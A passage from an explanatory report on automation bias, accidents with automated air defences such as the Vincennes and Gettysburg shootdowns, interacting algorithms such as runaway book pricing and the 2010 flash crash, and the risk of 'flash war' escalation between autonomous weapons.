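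The captain had only about four minutes to judge the aircraft, and crew members told him it was descending and gaining speed as it approached. Navy investigators later found from the ship's recordings that Aegis had correctly tracked it climbing. The airliner had also been transmitting a civilian code, although one operator reported a military one. The investigators concluded that, under stress, the crew had interpreted what they saw to fit the attack they expected.

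In this case the error came from human judgment. A rule that allowed fire only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner, because the computer had the right altitude. But it would also have prevented fire at a fighter that climbed before releasing its weapons, so the Navy could not simply have handed the decision to the computer.

The system's data were correct, but the way it presented them may also have contributed to the crew's error. The large display screens did not show whether a contact was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings during a gun battle. The system had also changed the number it assigned to the airliner and given the old number to another aircraft, which may have contributed to the false report of a descent. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Ding uses the Vincennes as one of four cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces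 buy and develop software contribute to accidents. On this view, the mistake began partly with designers who had not considered what a crew would need to see in a four-minute crisis.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Both the equipment and the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg performed badly when it shot down a friendly jet over the Red Sea in December 2024. The cruiser was responsible for defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and the ships with it from air attack. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been firing drones and missiles at American ships for more than a year.

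The Navy's investigation described many failures in the weeks and hours before the shootdown. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not taken part in planning the day's strikes on Yemen. Its IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, but the sailors on watch that night did not know it was not working. Link 16, a network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, was also unreliable and had been down for about three hours that evening.

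Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than expected, and commanders sent some returning jets to defend against drones and missiles. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors to express concern. Later, people aboard the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed, but two F/A-18 Super Hornets were still approaching the carrier and appeared in the system as "unknown". The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored coverage only shortly before the shots.

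The crew then mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, the cruiser fired at both. The two airmen in the first jet survived by ejecting before the missile reached it. The second jet's crew watched a missile follow them until its motor burned out. It passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

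People noticed the mistake quickly. At 11:25 the carrier group's lawyer saw the symbols for friendly aircraft on a contact previously identified as a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who supervised the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire. The War Zone reports that other calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard. The cruiser had fired two missiles in about a minute, and at that pace it could have fired about ten in five minutes.

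The investigation put most of the blame on the captain and judged his decision to fire wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and, on the cruiser, a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members challenging a decision they believe is wrong. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

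Human judgment is a weaker safeguard when it depends on the same faulty sensor as the machine. On the Gettysburg, the faulty IFF made it harder for the system to recognize the jets and for the crew to discover that it hadn't. The crew had to judge the contact without much of the evidence that could have shown them their mistake.

A Navy official told reporters that the software problem in connecting IFF with the Aegis system existed "across the board", according to The War Zone. More than 30 warships had taken part in sustained fighting in the region, and the Navy spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis after the incident. This was a common-mode weakness, meaning that the same fault could affect many ships. Separate crews making their own decisions may have prevented repeated shootdowns, although luck and differences in the ships' circumstances could also explain why they did not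 happen.

The Vincennes and the Gettysburg both had Aegis, which operates under preset rules and the clear authority of the captain. These arrangements make it easier to know who is in charge, but the captain can still be badly informed. The two cases cannot show how often Aegis crews make such mistakes, because the public learns much less about when crews correctly held their fire.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

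The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He identified two properties that together make this likely. A system is complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that operators don't expect and can't readily see. It is tightly coupled if one failure quickly causes another, leaving little time or slack to intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

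His best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaking seal entered an unrelated system, which shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. They knew almost at once that something was wrong, and spent most of that time trying to understand it.

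Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems put contradictory demands on the people who run them. People near a problem need to investigate and improvise because the system is complex, but they also need to give fast, rehearsed responses under central control because it is tightly coupled. The Patriot crews of 2003 had rehearsed responses but needed to improvise. Giving every operator more freedom might have saved the aircraft that the crews shot down, but it would have made it harder to stop a fast missile.

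The high-reliability school, which grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley in the 1980s, replied that some organizations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied air traffic control, nuclear power and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. They found constant training, several people checking the same task, and close attention to small errors. They also found that although a carrier normally follows a strict hierarchy, a junior sailor who sees a danger on the flight deck can stop a landing. Organizations can therefore ease Perrow's contradiction by switching between central control and local judgment as conditions change.

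In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He chose a hard case for Perrow's theory, since few organizations had more money, discipline or reason to avoid an accident. He found a long series of dangerous incidents, some caused by the safeguards themselves. One night during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and raised an alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons until an officer stopped them.

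Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He added a political reason, which is that organizations often hide mistakes or blame junior people for them, making it harder to learn. But no American nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, and no false alarm has started a war. The high-reliability school can treat near misses that people caught as evidence that the safeguards work, while Sagan thought they showed how much had depended on luck. The record fits both readings because nobody can rerun the Cold War to see how often it would have ended differently.

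The recent naval record gives some support to both theories. In the same deployment as the shootdown, the carrier Truman lost another jet when a cable that catches landing aircraft failed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command traced the failure to a faulty part and found that inadequate maintenance, too few people and insufficient training contributed. Carrier flight decks are the high-reliability school's favourite example, and their good record evidently depends on practices that a navy must work to maintain. Hawley draws on both theories. He calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents and also says that Patriot units did not meet the standard of high-reliability organizations.

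Ding thinks both schools overlook how armed forces develop their systems. He also examines the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. Hawley makes a similar point about Patriot. Tests with real operators come late in development, so a crew may spend years compensating for a confusing design that a few afternoons of testing a prototype could have exposed.

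The safety record of high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carrier crews, is less reassuring for autonomous weapons because these weapons can attack so quickly. A sailor can stop a landing because there is time to see the danger and shout. Careful crews can probably make a ship or battery that fires a few missiles a minute much safer. They can do far less when 200 drones are making attack decisions every few seconds, unless commanders also limit how many drones can fail together.

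### Experiments on automation bias

Laboratory studies can show whether people would have done better without a machine's advice, which accident reports cannot. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit task. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges were always accurate.

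On events that the aid failed to report, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, although the gauges contradicted it. These students had the information they needed to catch the errors but often did not use it.

An operator may therefore add less safety than a designer expects. Suppose software misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000, and the designer expects the operator to catch nine out of ten of these mistakes. The combined error rate would then be one in 10,000. If the operator instead accepts 65 per cent of the wrong classifications, the rate is 6.5 in 10,000. This calculation is only an illustration, because trained air-defence crews may do much better than students, or worse if they are exhausted and under attack.

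Horowitz and Kahn studied the question using a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States) to identify aircraft. Some participants then received advice that the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested and recorded whether participants changed their answers.

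The study found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were in themselves, and whether the adviser was described as well tested.

If the pattern holds for soldiers, a brief introduction to a new weapon might make some crews too trusting. But the study compared different people and did not train anyone, so it cannot show that an individual would pass through those stages. Sampling nine countries makes the result less likely to reflect one country's attitudes, but the task was unlike combat because the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no commander, no fatigue and nobody's life at risk.

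*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent experiment, in which more than 500 people saw brief images, tried to tell enemies from civilians, and decided whether to launch a simulated drone strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent.

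The participants could not look at the images again, so it was somewhat reasonable for them to defer to an adviser they believed competent. A crew that receives a label such as "missile" without the data behind it is similarly unable to check. The Skitka experiment is stronger evidence of bias, because its participants could have checked the gauges.

Adding a second person, a common response to these findings, did not reduce errors in a study published in 2000 by Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss events it had not reported. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong advice, which supports the Army's decision after 2003 to teach Patriot crews to question classifications. The training did not make participants better at noticing problems when the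 aid gave no warning.

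## What happens when opposing automated systems react to each other

When two opposing automated systems react to each other, their interaction can cause harm even if each does what its designers intended. A crew can stop a faulty weapon if it notices the fault in time, but in these cases there may be no fault to notice. One of the clearest documented cases involves two online booksellers.

### A biology book for $23 million

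In the spring of 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on fruit fly development. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) explains why the prices of both new copies rose every day.

The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) explains that Amazon lets outside sellers set prices with programs that take competitors' prices into account. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price for the book at 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

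Each rule made commercial sense. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. Eisen suspected that bordeebook did not have a copy and was relying on its many good reviews to attract a buyer. If so, it would have to buy the book from profnath to fill an order, so it had to charge considerably more.

Neither program would have caused trouble against a fixed price. If profnath had never changed its price, bordeebook would have added 27 per cent and stopped there. A test of either program against a competitor that stood still would therefore have found nothing wrong. Together, however, the two rules multiplied the price in every round by

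0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The price therefore rose by almost 27 per cent a day. The later prices in the table are calculated from the first ones that Eisen's laboratory saw, and the last row matches the peak he recorded on 18 April.

| Round | profnath's price ($ million) | bordeebook's price ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.73 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 3.54 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 7.22 |
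| 10 | 18.65 | 23.70 |

Profnath undercut bordeebook by so little that any bordeebook markup above about 0.17 per cent would have made the price rise, and the size of the markup affected only how fast it rose.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If both sellers had then left their rules alone, the price would have passed $23 million again after about 51 daily rounds. Eisen pointed out that neither program checked whether its prices were sensible. A check in just one of them would have been enough to stop the rise. If profnath's program had capped its price at $500, for example, bordeebook's price would have stopped at about $635.

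### When responses grow and when they die out

The same arithmetic can illustrate a military encounter, although it does not describe any real weapon. Suppose two states, A and B, patrol a border with automated systems whose activity is measured in drones sent or shots fired. A's system responds with *a* times B's last level of activity, and B's responds with *b* times A's. Each full round multiplies the activity by *ab*, so *n* rounds multiply it by (*ab*)ⁿ. The activity grows if *ab* is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1.

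With *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1.1, each round multiplies activity by 1.32. A hundredfold rise takes ln 100 / ln 1.32 ≈ 16.6 rounds, or 17 full rounds. At two seconds a round, that takes 34 seconds. At one round a day, it takes 17 days, which gives officials time to telephone each other and change the orders. The response rules cause the growth in both cases, but the faster exchange leaves officials no time to stop it.

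| *a* | *b* | *ab* | Activity after 17 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.32 | 112 times the original |
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 5 times the original |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | Half the original |

Activity can grow even if one side always answers with slightly less than it receives, as profnath did. But one side can also calm an exchange by holding back enough. If A answers with 1.2 times what it receives, B can make the exchange die out by answering with less than 1/1.2, or about 0.83, times what it receives. To choose that level, B has to know how A's system responds, which A has good reason to keep secret.

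Sensor errors can cause two systems to escalate even if each is designed to respond with less than it receives. If both sides aim to respond with 0.95 times what they receive, activity should fall by about 10 per cent a round (one response from each side). If both also overestimate the other's actions by 10 per cent, each responds with 1.045 times what it receives, and activity rises by about 9 per cent a round.

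Delay also does more harm here than with a single faulty weapon. Doubling the delay doubles the number of attacks by one battery, but it squares the factor by which a growing exchange multiplies. The first pair in the table increases its activity about a hundredfold in 34 seconds and would increase it more than ten thousandfold in 68 seconds if nothing else intervened.

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson used related equations in the 1930s to study arms races, in which a round might last a year. His equations included the cost of arming, which slows each side's buildup. The simple version here leaves out costs, limits on ammunition and any change of mind, so it describes the start of an exchange better than the end.

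### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide a larger example, in which many programs interacted with serious consequences. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulate US futures and shares, reconstructed the event in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

Share prices had already fallen that day amid worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, though the company had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

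High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, were among the first buyers. They did not want to hold many contracts for long, so they soon sold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, which the company's program measured, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. By then, most other buyers had withdrawn.

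This could happen without any of the programs malfunctioning. The high-frequency traders followed much the same strategy as on the three previous days, and the selling program kept to its 9 per cent target. The selling program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, which is usually a reasonable assumption.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, said the pause had given traders the chance to provide "much needed liquidity", meaning willing buyers and sellers. The company was praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' timeline supports its account.

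Trading in individual shares went wrong in a different way. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop after sudden price changes so that people could check what was happening. So many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier level, some at a penny. The main share indices, already down more than 4 per cent on the day, lost another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes before recovering most of that loss. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

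Pausing trading for everyone helped the futures market, but individual firms made the share market worse by pausing separately. An army that builds an automatic stop into its weapons would be like those firms, because the stop would not apply to its opponent.

### How exchange circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker is a preset rule that halts automated activity when it crosses a warning threshold. American exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987. The breakers did not halt trading in May 2010 because the overall fall stayed below the 10 per cent threshold then in force. Regulators have since lowered the threshold and added breakers for individual shares.

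Today a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts all US share trading for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. A 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. The breaker for a single share uses a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band extends 5 per cent in each direction. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

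FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, a guide from the body that oversees American brokers, explains that all other markets must observe such a pause. Traders therefore cannot avoid it by going elsewhere, and no firm loses business to a rival by stopping.

The exchanges also keep records of how the breakers perform and can adjust them. The market-wide breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to TD Ameritrade, a brokerage. The *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, by the exchanges' committee for the single-share breakers, found no need to change the price bands. Overnight trading, which has fewer buyers and sellers, will get its own 20 per cent bands, expected to start on 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes these bands as a first step that the exchanges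 will revise once they have data.

### Where the comparison with war breaks down

*Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article by two scholars and an American infantry officer, uses the 2010 stock market crash as a warning about military AI. The New York Stock Exchange, rather than individual traders, triggers the circuit breaker that halts trading, but the article concedes that war has no central authority that can stop both sides at once. It proposes a treaty to fill this gap. Without an agreement, a commander who pauses first has to trust that the enemy will do the same.

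Both trading firms and armies keep their software secret, but market prices are public, and regulators can demand a firm's records. Even with this information, two US regulators needed almost five months to publish their full account of a crash that lasted minutes. Officers in a crisis would have to rely on their own sensors and incomplete intelligence, because their opponent would have no reason to share its data.

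An opponent can also exploit an automated system whose responses are predictable. Eisen and his colleagues soon began to think about how to exploit two sellers whose prices they could predict to five significant digits. On an exchange, some forms of such manipulation are crimes. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. American authorities said his orders had contributed to the 2010 crash. In war, deception is normal, and the law permits decoys and false signals. An army that has learned how the enemy's system responds can provoke it deliberately, perhaps to use up its interceptors, and may trigger a larger response than it intended.

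Automated interaction is more dangerous in war than in a market because of these three differences and because nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. Physical limits reduce the danger by slowing the exchange. A trading program can send another order almost instantly and at hardly any cost, but a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs eight minutes to cover 20 kilometres. If each round of an exchange involves one such flight, 17 rounds take more than two hours, so commanders have time to notice and intervene.

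Only some military systems, such as jammers, radars, cyber tools and weapons already within range of each other, can realistically react to each other every few seconds. These fast exchanges can do little damage. If a jammer and a radio each raise their power in response to the other, for example, they soon reach the limits of their transmitters and nobody is hurt. The danger comes from fast exchanges in which the systems also release weapons.

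### The argument for a flash war

Scharre, Altmann and Sauer believe that armed forces could create this dangerous situation. Scharre explains that to control an autonomous system effectively, its operator must be able to predict what it will do in its surroundings and correct it when it does something else. An opposing automated system makes both harder, because its behaviour is part of those surroundings and its speed leaves less time for correction. Scharre also warns that an enemy may manipulate a weapon's behaviour in ways its designer cannot fully anticipate.

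In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer describe how opposing autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis. Two states deploy groups of these weapons close to each other, perhaps at sea. Each group monitors the other for signs of attack. A group that waited for a human decision could be destroyed before it fired, so each side programs its weapons to respond at once. Nobody has tested the two control programs together. Then a sensor mistakes a reflection of the sun for a rocket flame, or one group makes a sudden turn that the other's software classifies as an attack. One side's weapons fire, the other's fire back, and the fighting spreads before anyone understands how it began.

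The argument applies even to well-made weapons, provided that the systems can attack each other, their rules make them respond quickly, and they receive a false or ambiguous signal. States adopt these quick-response rules because they fear losing their weapons, so better engineering alone would not remove the rules.

In *The Machine Beneath*, three American officers (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) describe a fictional war between the United States and China on 17 May 2024 in which no autonomous weapon fires. Both governments rely on decision-support systems, and the Chinese system can start non-lethal preparations by itself, such as moving supplies and satellites. After two ships collide, the American system detects these preparations and reports signs of an attack. American leaders order a show of force. The Chinese system classifies this as preparation for a strike and recommends striking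 first. Leaders on both sides approve each use of force, and millions of people are dead less than two hours after the collision.

The story is fiction, so it is not evidence that such a war is likely, but it does show that human approval at every step need not break the cycle. If leaders routinely accept what their systems recommend, their approval adds minutes to each round but leaves *a* and *b* unchanged. The war in the story is also slower than a flash war in the strict sense. The leaders have time to intervene but lack a reason to doubt the advice. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law similarly predicts that human involvement might only delay escalation.

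The center's reading of the 2010 crash is less reliable because it treats high-frequency trading programs as the primary drivers, whereas the regulators' account begins with one very large sale in a market that already had few buyers. If the crash happened because a large order was placed in a fragile market without regard to conditions, slowing automated systems down would not be enough, and commanders should also worry about a clumsy move in a tense situation.

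### What sceptics reply

Sceptics point out that most existing autonomous weapons attack only a few types of target and cannot decide to widen a war. Two warships can sit near each other with their Phalanx guns in automatic mode and nothing will happen, because each gun fires only at fast objects approaching its own ship. An exchange can grow only if one system's actions trigger a response from the other.

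This reply applies to many weapons but not all. Suppose twelve Magpies, the hypothetical radar-hunting munitions, search near a border. An air-defence network detects one of them diving and switches on two more radars to track it. The new radars attract two more Magpies, the network responds by switching on four more radars, and so on. The activity doubles each round even though both systems have narrow, fixed targets. But the target list limits the damage to radars and whatever is near them, and the exchange ends once all twelve Magpies have dived.

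The example also illustrates the sceptics' second point, that forces run out of munitions. An arsenal cannot supply a hundredfold increase for long, whereas a price can rise without limit. This limit is more reassuring when arsenals are small. Suppose each side has 1,000 munitions ready to fire, the exchange begins with one shot, and the sides respond with *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1.1. If each round takes two seconds, both sides run out in the 21st round, after about 42 seconds and 2,000 munitions fired in total. With 20 munitions each, they would run out in the eighth round, after firing 40 in total.

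The strongest reply is that commanders can cap a weapon's response. They could require a new order before a patrol's software releases more than ten munitions, or prevent it from firing across a border. A cap on one side is enough to stop the growth. If A fires at most ten shots in a round and B answers with 1.1 times what it receives, B levels off at eleven. A $500 limit in one seller's program would have held down both prices in the same way. To stop the exchange, A would also need a limit on its total shots.

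Caps on the number of shots are easy to implement, and testers can check them without knowing the opponent's software. But an enemy who learns that a ship will fire only ten interceptors can send eleven missiles. A captain may therefore accept a low cap on a peacetime patrol but insist on a much higher one when an attack seems likely, which is also when a false signal is most dangerous. A low cap is less risky for offensive weapons, because holding fire for a minute rarely leads to the loss of a ship.

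The sceptics therefore have a good answer to the claim that any encounter between autonomous weapons could run out of control, but their answer is weaker when both sides keep large stocks of fast weapons within range of each other, fear a first strike, and have raised or removed their caps.

### Has a flash war ever happened?

No flash war appears in the public record. The incidents that come closest all lack an essential part of it.

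In Iraq in 2003, an F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery in reaction to its radar. But he fired the shot himself, both sides belonged to the same coalition, and the exchange ended after one round. The Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns involved automated equipment on only one side.

The Forge cites an exchange in February 2018 as a case of uncontrolled escalation. Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the airbase that had launched it. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. Each action provoked a larger one, as in the model with *ab* above 1. But Israeli leaders chose to retaliate, and the exchange was slow enough for Russia to intervene and calm it. Russia had influence over one side and contact with the other, so it was closer to a referee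 than anyone would be in a 34-second exchange.

Large numbers of drones, jammers and air defences have operated against each other in the war in Ukraine, but there is no publicly known case there of automated systems widening the fighting by themselves.

The lack of any known flash war is only weak evidence that one could not happen. Autonomous weapons that can attack each other have seldom met in large numbers, so there have been few opportunities for one. Armed forces also keep most records of such encounters secret. A brief automated exchange that died out could look like an ordinary skirmish to outsiders, and perhaps to the officers involved, unless someone compared both sides' logs.

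## How an unintended attack could widen a war

A mistaken attack can widen a war even if no automated system responds to it, because a government must still decide what the attack meant. Suppose a Magpie, the hypothetical radar-hunting munition, drifts over a border and destroys a radar, killing six technicians. For this to lead to retaliation, the country that lost the radar must detect the attack, attribute it to someone, judge it intentional and choose to hit back.

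### Four steps from a strike to a reply

The chance of retaliation is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. The percentages below are invented to show how autonomy might make some steps more likely and others less likely.

| Step | Weapon with a human operator | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Victim detects the attack | 95% | 95% |
| Victim attributes it | 90% | 70% |
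| Victim reads it as intended | 40% | 60% |
| Victim retaliates | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 17% | 20% |

In this example, autonomy raises the overall chance of retaliation only slightly, and the number of incidents matters far more. If four mistaken attacks occur in one crisis and the victim judges each separately, a 17 per cent chance of retaliation per attack becomes a 53 per cent chance that the victim retaliates at least once. The calculation leaves out governments that retaliate for an attack they know was an accident.

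An autonomous weapon can carry out an attack without its own side knowing, even though the victim usually will. Nobody watches a Magpie strike, so the Army may first learn of the technicians' deaths from the other government. If the Army has already denied the attack in good faith, it will appear to have lied.

Autonomous weapons may make it harder to identify an attacker. A drone has no pilot to capture, a weapon without a radio link sends no signal to trace, and several armies may own the same model. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit two Saudi oil plants. The Houthis claimed the attack, American and Saudi officials blamed Iran, and neither government responded with a military strike. A country that is unsure who attacked it can hold back in this way, but it can also strike the wrong country.

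Autonomy probably does the most harm when the victim tries to judge the attacker's intent. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that governments tend to see an opponent's behaviour as more centralized and planned than it is. A government could easily make this mistake about an attack that no officer ordered. The mistake is even more likely after a common-mode failure, because twelve Magpies that dive on twelve wrong radars within a minute look like the start of an air campaign. But autonomy also lets the attacker truthfully say that no officer ordered the attack, and a government that doesn't want a war may be glad to accept that explanation.

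The decision to retaliate depends mostly on things that have little to do with the weapon, such as the number of dead, public anger and the leader's reputation. It also depends on how dangerous waiting seems.

### War through fear and through side effects

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why waiting can seem dangerous even when nobody wants to fight. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may fear that the burglar is about to shoot, the burglar may fear that the householder will shoot out of fear, and either may fire in self-defence. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

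Weapons that favour whoever fires first can make the fear of an enemy attack more dangerous. Suppose a leader assigns a loss of 0 to peace, 100 to a war in which the enemy strikes first, and 60 to a war in which the leader's own side strikes first. If *p* is the chance that the enemy is about to strike, waiting brings an average loss of 100*p*, so striking first looks better once *p* exceeds 60 per cent. If new weapons reduce the loss from striking first to 20, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. A mistaken attack that raises the leader's estimate of *p* from 5 to 30 per cent could then start a war, although waiting would still have looked better with the older weapons. The other side can make the same calculation. It knows that its stray weapon has frightened the victim, so it has more reason to expect an attack and to strike first itself.

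Leaders have other options, such as moving forces out of range, and few would risk a war on such an estimate. Autonomy also doesn't always lower the threshold. Fast weapons stationed close together increase the advantage of firing first, while a large force of cheap, scattered drones reduces it because an enemy can't destroy them all in one attack.

The political scientist Barry Posen described how a war could widen without a mistaken attack. In a 1982 article on NATO's northern flank, and later in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), he examined a war that NATO and the Soviet Union began without nuclear weapons. NATO navies planned to hunt submarines in northern waters, where the Soviet Union also kept submarines that carried nuclear missiles. If those submarines began to disappear, Soviet leaders might have concluded that NATO was trying to disarm them, and might have used their nuclear weapons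 before they lost them. Posen attributed this risk to the armed forces' preference for offensive operations, the confusion of war, and the difficulty of telling a defensive step from a threatening one.

His account applies readily to the Magpie. If one of the twelve radar types on its list also warns of nuclear attack, a commander who wants only to clear a path for aircraft may blind the enemy's nuclear command, even though the munition works perfectly. Reviewers could catch this by asking what else each radar does, which concerns the opponent's forces more than the weapon.

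### RAND's game of thinking machines

RAND, an American research institute, explored such ideas in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020). The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies, including Japan and South Korea, had fielded large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, published an account of the players' moves.

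In the wargame, China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States launched a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier. American and Japanese ships then exercised around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched at first, then followed its AI system's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.

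China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies found this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a full missile attack on the allied fleet, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The game ended there, but the American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

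RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The players' moves suggest at least two other causes. American players could not interpret a blockade that a machine had recommended, and China may have seen attacks on empty ships and aircraft as a low-risk way to apply pressure. The deadliest step, sinking the submarine, was a human decision. According to the Sasakawa account, RAND judged escalation least likely where people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as on the allied side, and most likely where machines decide and people are in the line of fire, as on China's. The allied arrangement was more cautious, but it left China to choose when to escalate.

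A single game can show that a chain of events is plausible and reveal steps that planners had not considered, but it cannot show how probable the chain is. Other players might have ignored the blockade. Without a matching game in which both sides used only crewed forces, nobody can say how much of the escalation was due to autonomy. Burgess Laird, a co-author of the report, complained in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that exaggerated forecasts had too much influence on the debate about AI in war.

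### Losses that leaders absorbed

Erik Lin-Greenberg, whose work The Forge cites, ran matching games for *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan an American response in a fictional crisis. A missile from the hostile state of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

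All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, random assignment would have produced this split only once in 35 times. The consensus on one drone team was "We are not going to war over a Predator," and its members joked about sending Katunia a bill. The drone teams still wanted to deter further attacks, so they proposed measures such as fighter escorts, diplomatic protests and a show of force.

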